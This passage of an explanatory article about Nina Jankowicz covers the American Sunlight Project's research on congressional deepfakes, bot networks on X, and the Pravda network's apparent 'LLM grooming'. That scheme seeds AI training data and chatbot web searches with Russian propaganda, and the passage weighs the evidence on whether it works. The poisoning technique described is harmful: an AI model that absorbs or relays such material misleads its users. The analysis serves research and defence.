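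The disclosure is still useful because an American official whom Jankowicz briefed on disinformation had reason to want to know that her employer took money from an allied government with its own interest in the subject. She has not hidden the funding. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *Biden Disinformation Czar Backs Foreign Penalties Against American Platforms*, a hostile account, quotes her written statement that she had managed programmes "funded by both the UK and the US".

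### Finding herself in a deepfake

Deepfake sexual abuse is the use of AI to make sexual images or video of a real person without their consent. Researchers also call the material non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), though that term can include real private pictures. Some makers put a woman's face onto a pornographic performer's body. Others use "nudify" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude within seconds.

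In 2023 Jankowicz learned from a Google Alert that there were deepfake videos of her. She wrote about it that year in The Atlantic, criticising lawmakers and regulators for leaving victims without a remedy. She later told The 19th, a news outlet that covers gender and politics, that even a victim who makes a copyright claim against the original poster cannot stop copies from spreading, and that the people who make or share them face no consequences. The Markup also ran that article, under the title *1 in 6 Congresswomen Targeted by AI-Generated Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*.

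In September 2023 TIME named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI, although she doesn't build AI systems. Its profile covered the attacks on her while she was at DHS and her work at CIR against online abuse, including deepfake pornography.

### Counting deepfakes of members of Congress

In December 2024 her nonprofit, the American Sunlight Project (ASP), published what The 19th called a first-of-its-kind study of deepfakes of members of Congress. The researchers built a custom search engine and searched 11 well-known deepfake sites for every member's name, including nicknames and abbreviations. They found 35,239 mentions of 26 members, 25 of them women. ASP did not name the members, to avoid encouraging people to search for the images, but it warned their offices and offered advice and mental health resources.

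One video can produce several mentions if a member's name is in its title and tags, or if users post it on more than one site, so the average of about 1,355 mentions per member doesn't mean that each appeared in 1,355 fakes. A name search can also miss fakes that nobody has labelled, so the number of fakes could be lower or higher than the number of mentions. ASP blurred this difference in its announcement, *Deepfake Pornography Targeting Members of Congress*, whose subtitle refers to "Tens of Thousands of Pieces of Deepfake Sexual Abuse".

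The count of members is more solid. ASP said that nearly one in six women in Congress was affected, which The 19th gave as nearly 16%, against one in 386 men. It also said that women were "70 times more likely" to appear. The published figures imply roughly the following:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Members found on the sites | 25 | 1 |
| Members of Congress (number of women inferred from the 16%) | about 156 | 386 |
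| Share found | 16% | 0.26% |

Dividing one share by the other gives about 62, or 64 if one starts from "one in six", not 70. ASP may have compared odds, meaning the number of members found divided by the number not found, which gives about 73. A statistical model that also took account of age or party could bring that down to 70. The ratio also depends heavily on one man. If the researchers had found a second, it would have dropped to about 31, which is still very large. It is safer to say that almost all the members affected were women than to rely on any particular multiple.

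Party and home state made no difference, but younger members were more likely to appear. After ASP alerted the offices, the material depicting 14 members disappeared within 48 hours, and all or nearly all of the material was eventually removed for most of the 26. Some of the pages still showed up in Google searches, and nothing prevented users from uploading the images again.

ASP concluded that members of Congress enjoy a "disparity of privilege", since an ordinary woman would be very unlikely to get such a quick response. That is plausible, but the researchers couldn't explain the removals and allowed that they "may be coincidental", in which case the removals wouldn't be evidence of privilege. Testing the claim would require comparing how the same sites treat requests from private citizens.

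### What the law should do

ASP's lead researcher, Benjamin Shultz, has since extended the method to about 2,200 legislators in eight democracies, using about two dozen sites. *Who Gets Deepfaked?* reports that dozens of them appeared on the sites and that gender was again by far the strongest predictor. Age predicted little, unlike in the Congress study. Legislators from countries that explicitly ban deepfake sexual abuse were also less likely to appear, which Shultz interprets as a mild deterrent effect.

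These results are preliminary, and the finding about the law needs the most caution. The comparison covers only eight countries, so differences in language or in the sites' audiences could produce the same pattern. The search also shows only who appears on the sites, so it can't establish whether a ban made anyone stop.

Jankowicz wants both criminal penalties and a way for victims to sue. When ASP published its study, two bills had passed the Senate and were waiting in the House, and she told The 19th that it would be "a dereliction of duty" for Congress to pass neither. The bills work differently:

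- The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It became law in May 2025.
- The DEFIANCE Act would let victims sue people who make or share the images. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, and the Senate passed a new version in January 2026.

The free-speech objections mostly concern how lawmakers define the harm and what platforms do to avoid liability. A company with 48 hours to act has little time to check a complaint and risks little by deleting a lawful post, so a false complaint could lead it to remove satire or news reporting. This criticism applies much more to the Take It Down Act's removal rule than to the DEFIANCE Act, under which a court would hear both sides before ordering anyone to pay.

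Jankowicz replies that the abuse itself suppresses speech, because it shows every woman what may happen to her if she speaks in public. Sophie Maddocks, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, made the same argument to The 19th, whose article cites research that 41% of women aged 18 to 29 censor themselves to avoid online harassment. Maddocks described this as "almost half of the population", but the figure covers only one age group of women. It also covers harassment of every kind, so it can't show how much of the self-censorship is due to deepfakes. The figure doesn't resolve the objection about hasty removals either, because a law that protects some women's speech can still cause other people's to be deleted. Shultz worries instead that the current laws mostly act after the harm is done. Users repost deleted images within hours and new nudify apps keep appearing, a cycle he calls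 "Whack-A-Troll", Jankowicz's old phrase for chasing fake accounts.

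## What is the American Sunlight Project, and what has it found?

The American Sunlight Project (ASP) is a Washington nonprofit that investigates deceptive online campaigns and presses governments and technology companies to respond to them. Jankowicz launched it in April 2024, the month she left CIR, with Carlos Álvarez-Aranyos, who had run communications for the advocacy group Protect Democracy. They said its aim was "increasing the cost of lies that undermine our democracy". In the New York Times article *New Group Joins the Political Fight Over Disinformation Online* (2024), she explained that more and more researchers were facing political attacks, and that their institutions either forbade them to respond or responded too weakly.

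In The Scholarly Kitchen's *The American Sunlight Project Wants to Make It More Costly* (2024), Jankowicz said that ASP would trace how a story travels from anonymous forums to fringe sites, then to mainstream news and politicians, but would not check facts or flag posts. Her co-founder Álvarez-Aranyos added that they had "no interest in arbitrating truth" and would expose people who lie with malign intent. That position was prudent after the "Ministry of Truth" affair, but it is hard to hold completely, because by the founders' own definition disinformation has to be false or misleading, and someone at ASP must still decide what is true.

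ASP's first campaign opposed congressional investigations of disinformation researchers. On 22 April 2024 it wrote to the Republican-led House Oversight and Judiciary committees, accusing them of misconstruing the researchers' work. Its spokesman, Eddie Vale, told the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, that the immediate goal was to make the committees release full transcripts of their interviews. Soave (2024) called that goal laudable in *Nina Jankowicz, Disinformation Czar, Is Back in Action*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, but pointed out that the letter contained no example of misconstrued research and no figures to support its suggestion that the attacks fell mainly on women. The Judiciary Committee published Jankowicz's transcript the following month, though the letter may not have been the reason.

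### Donors and party ties

ASP is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby, can pay for political advertising and does not have to name its donors. Vale said at the launch that ASP had a budget of at least $1 million. Its 2024 tax return, which Siviq has republished, shows revenue of $979,707 and spending of $710,386. Just over half of the revenue came from one $500,000 gift of shares. ASP paid Jankowicz $135,000 and Álvarez-Aranyos $120,000, and they held two of the three seats on its board. The Mediators Foundation has hosted an educational arm of ASP, directed by Jankowicz, but its description of the project gives no financial figures.

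Jankowicz calls ASP bipartisan. At the launch she also called it "big tent", according to NewsBusters' *The 'Mary Poppins' of Censorship Is Back* (2024), a hostile account. The Daily Caller News Foundation objected that most of ASP's people came from the left. Vale was a veteran of Democratic campaigns. One adviser, Emily Horne, had worked in the Biden White House, while another, Katie Harbath, had worked on Republican campaigns. LittleSis' *American Sunlight Project*, a database entry on the group's connections, also lists Reed Galen, who worked for George W. Bush and John McCain. Galen later co-founded the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump Republicans, so his presence does little to reassure Trump's supporters.

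Jankowicz told The Scholarly Kitchen that she had criticised disinformation from the left, as well as what she considered an exaggerated response to Russia's interference in 2016. ASP's research gives this some support, since one study covers a network that imitated left-wing environmentalists. ASP's advocacy is much more one-sided. It began with a campaign against House Republicans, and ASP also attacked the "unstable second Trump administration" in a press release on Russian propaganda in AI models.

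ASP's name makes its secrecy about donors harder to defend. At its launch, ASP promised on social media to investigate and expose everyone who contributes to disinformation, including "those who fund it". Its *Report on Campus Protests Funding*, published in spring 2024, traced how commentators had exaggerated the financier George Soros's links to anti-Israel protests. One of the outlets it criticised then asked whether Soros funded ASP, and Álvarez-Aranyos would not say. Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner asked Jankowicz the same question at a House hearing in April 2025. She replied that the law did not require disclosure and that she did not want donors "to be threatened the way that I have been", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Former Biden Disinformation Czar Nina Jankowicz Refuses To Reveal Who Funds Her*. Baumgartner objected that she wanted "sunlight for other people"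 but not for her donors.

The threats against Jankowicz are real, and many groups across the political spectrum keep their donors private. But ASP could describe its large donors by type, or rule out particular ones, without endangering anyone. Outsiders now cannot tell whether the person who gave half of its first-year revenue has an interest in what it investigates.

### "Sleeper Agents" and EcoBoost

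In October 2024, weeks before the US presidential election, ASP published a study of more than 1,100 accounts on X. ASP's researchers judged the accounts likely to be automated because they posted hundreds of times a day and repeatedly reposted overt Russian propaganda within 60 seconds of its appearance. The accounts had produced over 100 million posts by July 2024, including material favouring Donald Trump and false claims about Kamala Harris's campaign, according to Arab News' *'Sleeper agent' bots on X fuel US election misinformation, study says*. ASP called them "sleeper agents" because some had escaped removal for as long as 15 years. X responded that its safety team remained "alert" to manipulation, the Kyiv Post reported.

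ASP checked the network again in November 2025 and found more than 800 of the accounts still active, with over 11.1 million posts in the previous year. That is about 38 posts per account per day, far fewer than the hundreds originally described, so either the network has slowed down or a minority of accounts does most of the posting.

Fast reposting is good evidence that accounts are automated, but it doesn't reliably show who controls them, because an enthusiast can also run a script. Jankowicz has been fairly careful about attributing control, calling the network "likely controlled by Russia". The number of posts also doesn't show how many people read them.

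In March 2025 the American Sunlight Project described EcoBoost, a smaller network on X. It said the network's 636 accounts used AI-generated images to pose as environmentalists and mainly targeted left-leaning users. The operators gave themselves away by posting fragments of computer code and badly translated Russian.

### The Pravda network

ASP's best-known research concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites that automatically copy and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Russian Telegram channels. VIGINUM, the French government's agency for countering foreign information operations, had exposed the network in February 2024. A year later, ASP's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025) added 108 web addresses (domains and subdomains), bringing the known total to 182. Other researchers were also finding some of the same addresses.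 Many of the addresses redirect to one another, so ASP counted 97 distinct sites. The new addresses extended the network well beyond Europe, to Africa, Asia, the Middle East and North America, and there were sites devoted to NATO and to the French president, Emmanuel Macron.

To estimate the network's output, the researchers picked ten of the 97 sites at random and counted what each published in 48 hours. The total was 2,134 articles, or 213.4 per site. Multiplying by 97, and then by the number of 48-hour periods in a year, gave them "more than 3.6 million articles per year". (They made a small slip in the multiplication. The correct result is nearly 3.8 million.)

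The estimate is rough because the sites differ so much. The Guinea-Bissau site published three articles in two days, while the Serbian-language site published 1,112, more than the other nine combined. If the random sample had missed the Serbian site, the same method would have given about 2 million a year. ASP argues that the true figure is probably higher, since the sample left out some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, a rate of over 600,000 a year. "Millions" is therefore a reasonable description, but ASP counted every appearance of an article, and the same article may appear on dozens of sites in several languages.

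The Pravda network's sites had very few readers. The American site had 955 visits in December 2024, and the average visit lasted 29 seconds. Half of the network's 67 Telegram channels had eight subscribers or fewer. The sites had no search function, the scrolling often failed, and photographs overlapped the text, while Russia's better-known propaganda outlets, such as RT, have clear layouts and work hard to attract an audience. ASP concluded that the network's most likely audience was the search-engine crawlers and scraping programs that gather text to train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind AI chatbots. It named the technique "LLM grooming".

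In public debate, that conclusion has become three separate claims: that the network's operators intend to influence AI models, that their material has reached the models, and that it changes what chatbots tell people. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

### Did the operators intend it?

The case for intent is circumstantial. Besides the network's poor design, ASP cites its search-engine optimisation and its launch in February 2023, three months after the release of ChatGPT. A footnote in ASP's report dates the launch to early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, though the oldest web addresses seem to date from 2023. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), calls the intent almost certain. It found that the network's main site offers crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes copying them in bulk much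 easier. But ordinary publishers also provide such directories to help search engines find their pages.

ASP offered two other explanations and noted that all three could be true at once. The operators may want to saturate the web so that news sites and Wikipedia editors cite their material, which has already happened on Wikipedia. They may also be relying on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a claim they have met repeatedly, especially from different sources. The motive could also be more mundane. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) notes that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. A contractor paid by the article might build something very like the Pravda network without caring who or what read it.

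Jankowicz has sometimes gone further than the report, which said the network "may" have been built to flood LLMs. Five weeks later she told Congress that the network was publishing "in order to" groom them, and spoke of "several hundred" sites, although the report had counted 97. In London that November she said "we surmise", which roughly matches the report's caution, but she returned to the firmer wording in her written evidence two weeks later.

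### Has the material reached AI models?

Pravda content has certainly reached a major source of training data. Common Crawl is a public archive of the web that many AI developers use, and each of its monthly releases contains roughly 2 billion items. DFRLab found only 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny share of the archive. DFRLab worries about obscure subjects on which there is little else to read, and about languages other than English, where training data is thinner.

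An article's presence in the archive does not prove that any model learned from it, because developers filter the data and remove duplicates. DFRLab tried to test for this by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening of an article and checking whether it could complete the rest from memory. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The model could not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, though the archive held nearly 10,000 pages from one of that operation's sites.

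The method could not show whether the model had absorbed the Pravda network's articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of them existed. The evidence from models' memories for DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised" therefore comes from RT and Chinese press releases. Newer models may have absorbed Pravda articles, but this audit did not examine those models.

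Chatbots can also pick up the material without having trained on it, by searching the web while they compose an answer. A company can block a list of websites from these searches, but removing something a model has already learned may require expensive retraining.

### Does it change what chatbots say?

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers. Jankowicz told Congress the following month that two independent organisations had confirmed that chatbots were citing the network.

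Alyukov and colleagues tested the claim on 22 April 2025 and got a much lower figure. They put 13 questions in English to four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2), using four instances of each in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21, or 5%, supported the false claim. Gemini had the highest rate, at 13.5%. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%, nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four of these used the site to support a falsehood. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source, though about a third treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

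Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions or its rules for scoring answers. They also say NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that identified it as disinformation. If that last criticism is right, 33% is too high. Their own figure is based on 416 answers to only 13 questions, asked on a single day, and a different 13 could easily have given a different rate. All the models they tested are now old.

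They attribute the remaining errors to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. Almost all the Pravda citations came in response to narrow questions that closely matched stories on the network, such as one about laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots used reputable coverage where it existed. They conclude that the problem is a shortage of good information and that there is little evidence of grooming.

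The first half of that conclusion is convincing, but the second does not quite follow. A propagandist who invents a laboratory and publishes the only articles about it both creates a data void and fills it, and the authors acknowledge that people can create such voids artificially. Someone who asks a chatbot about the laboratory will still get the propagandist's version. But the study does show that this rarely happened with questions on well-covered subjects, which are probably what most people ask about when they ask about the war.

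Common Crawl's archive held only 37 English Pravda pages in November 2024, so the models that NewsGuard and Alyukov's team tested the next spring probably found most of the material behind the errors through live search, although large developers also collect their own training data.

In November 2025, a month after the Alyukov study appeared, Jankowicz told British MPs that ASP had tested chatbots "a number of times" and that they produced Russian propaganda every time ASP asked about the war in Ukraine. She did not give the questions, sample or error rate, and the published evidence does not support such a broad claim.

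### Testimony in Washington and London

The House hearing of 1 April 2025 was about an alleged "censorship industrial complex" of officials, researchers and technology companies. Jankowicz (2025), in *Censorship-Industrial Complex*, called the complex a fiction. Her main example was the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers whom critics accused of censoring 22 million tweets in 2020. She said the group had collected that many for study and had identified 2,890 as breaking Twitter's rules. Twitter, she said, took no action on nearly two-thirds of those. By the same figures, Twitter did act on about a thousand, so the reports had some effect. She argued that researchers have a First Amendment right to tell a company what they have found.

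She also claimed that the courts had rejected the censorship allegation, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Murthy v. Missouri*. That overstates the ruling. The justices did not decide whether officials had broken the law, because they found that the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their particular injuries.

Jankowicz asked Congress to fund media literacy, international exchanges, independent research and the government's overseas broadcasters, and to coordinate better with allies. She accused the Trump administration of violating free speech more seriously than it claimed its predecessor had. As an example, she cited the arrest of Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish student whose visa the government had revoked, apparently over an article in a campus newspaper.

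On 18 November, Jankowicz told the UK Foreign Affairs Committee that the United States had "unilaterally disarmed" by closing or cutting the offices that tracked foreign influence operations, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. She wanted public relations firms to verify who their clients are, because states increasingly hire such firms to run influence campaigns. She also proposed moving the G7's rapid response mechanism, which shares information about foreign interference, further from government control. In *Disinformation diplomacy*, her written evidence that December, she asked Britain to support the BBC's international news, impose consequences on hostile states, and work with the European Union to replace the American money that research groups had lost. She had a professional interest in the last request because ASP is a research group of this kind.

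According to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation diplomacy* (2025), another witness, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the MPs that there was no strong evidence that such social media campaigns change election results in stable democracies. Jankowicz acknowledged the lack of good data but answered that voters have a right to make decisions without foreigners posing as fellow citizens to deceive them. This is a better argument than her claims about scale, because it would hold even if the campaigns had little effect.

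The Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group that opposes counter-disinformation work, accuses Jankowicz of asking foreign governments to do what the First Amendment forbids at home. It quotes her telling Canadian legislators that she was "in favor of fining the platforms", especially over "illegal or hateful content". She cited Britain's Online Safety Act as an existing example of such fines. The foundation also quotes her urging the European Parliament in April 2025 to stand firm against "another autocracy, the United States of America".

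These quotations show that she does support foreign penalties against American companies. Calling this an evasion of the First Amendment is a stronger claim, since Canada and Britain may regulate what companies do in their own countries and the US Constitution doesn't bind them. But platforms often apply the same rules everywhere, so a foreign fine can affect what Americans see, and much speech that people consider hateful is legal in the United States.

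In both countries, Jankowicz replied that sharing research is not censorship and that any response to foreign interference must preserve freedom of speech. That is a good answer to the accusations against researchers, but it does not address the fines, which a government would impose because of what people had said.

In 2026 Jankowicz discussed the events of 2022 again in her interview with Rupar and in her post *You're Wrong About Nina Jankowicz*, where she denied any censorship role, as she had to Congress and the UK committee in 2025.
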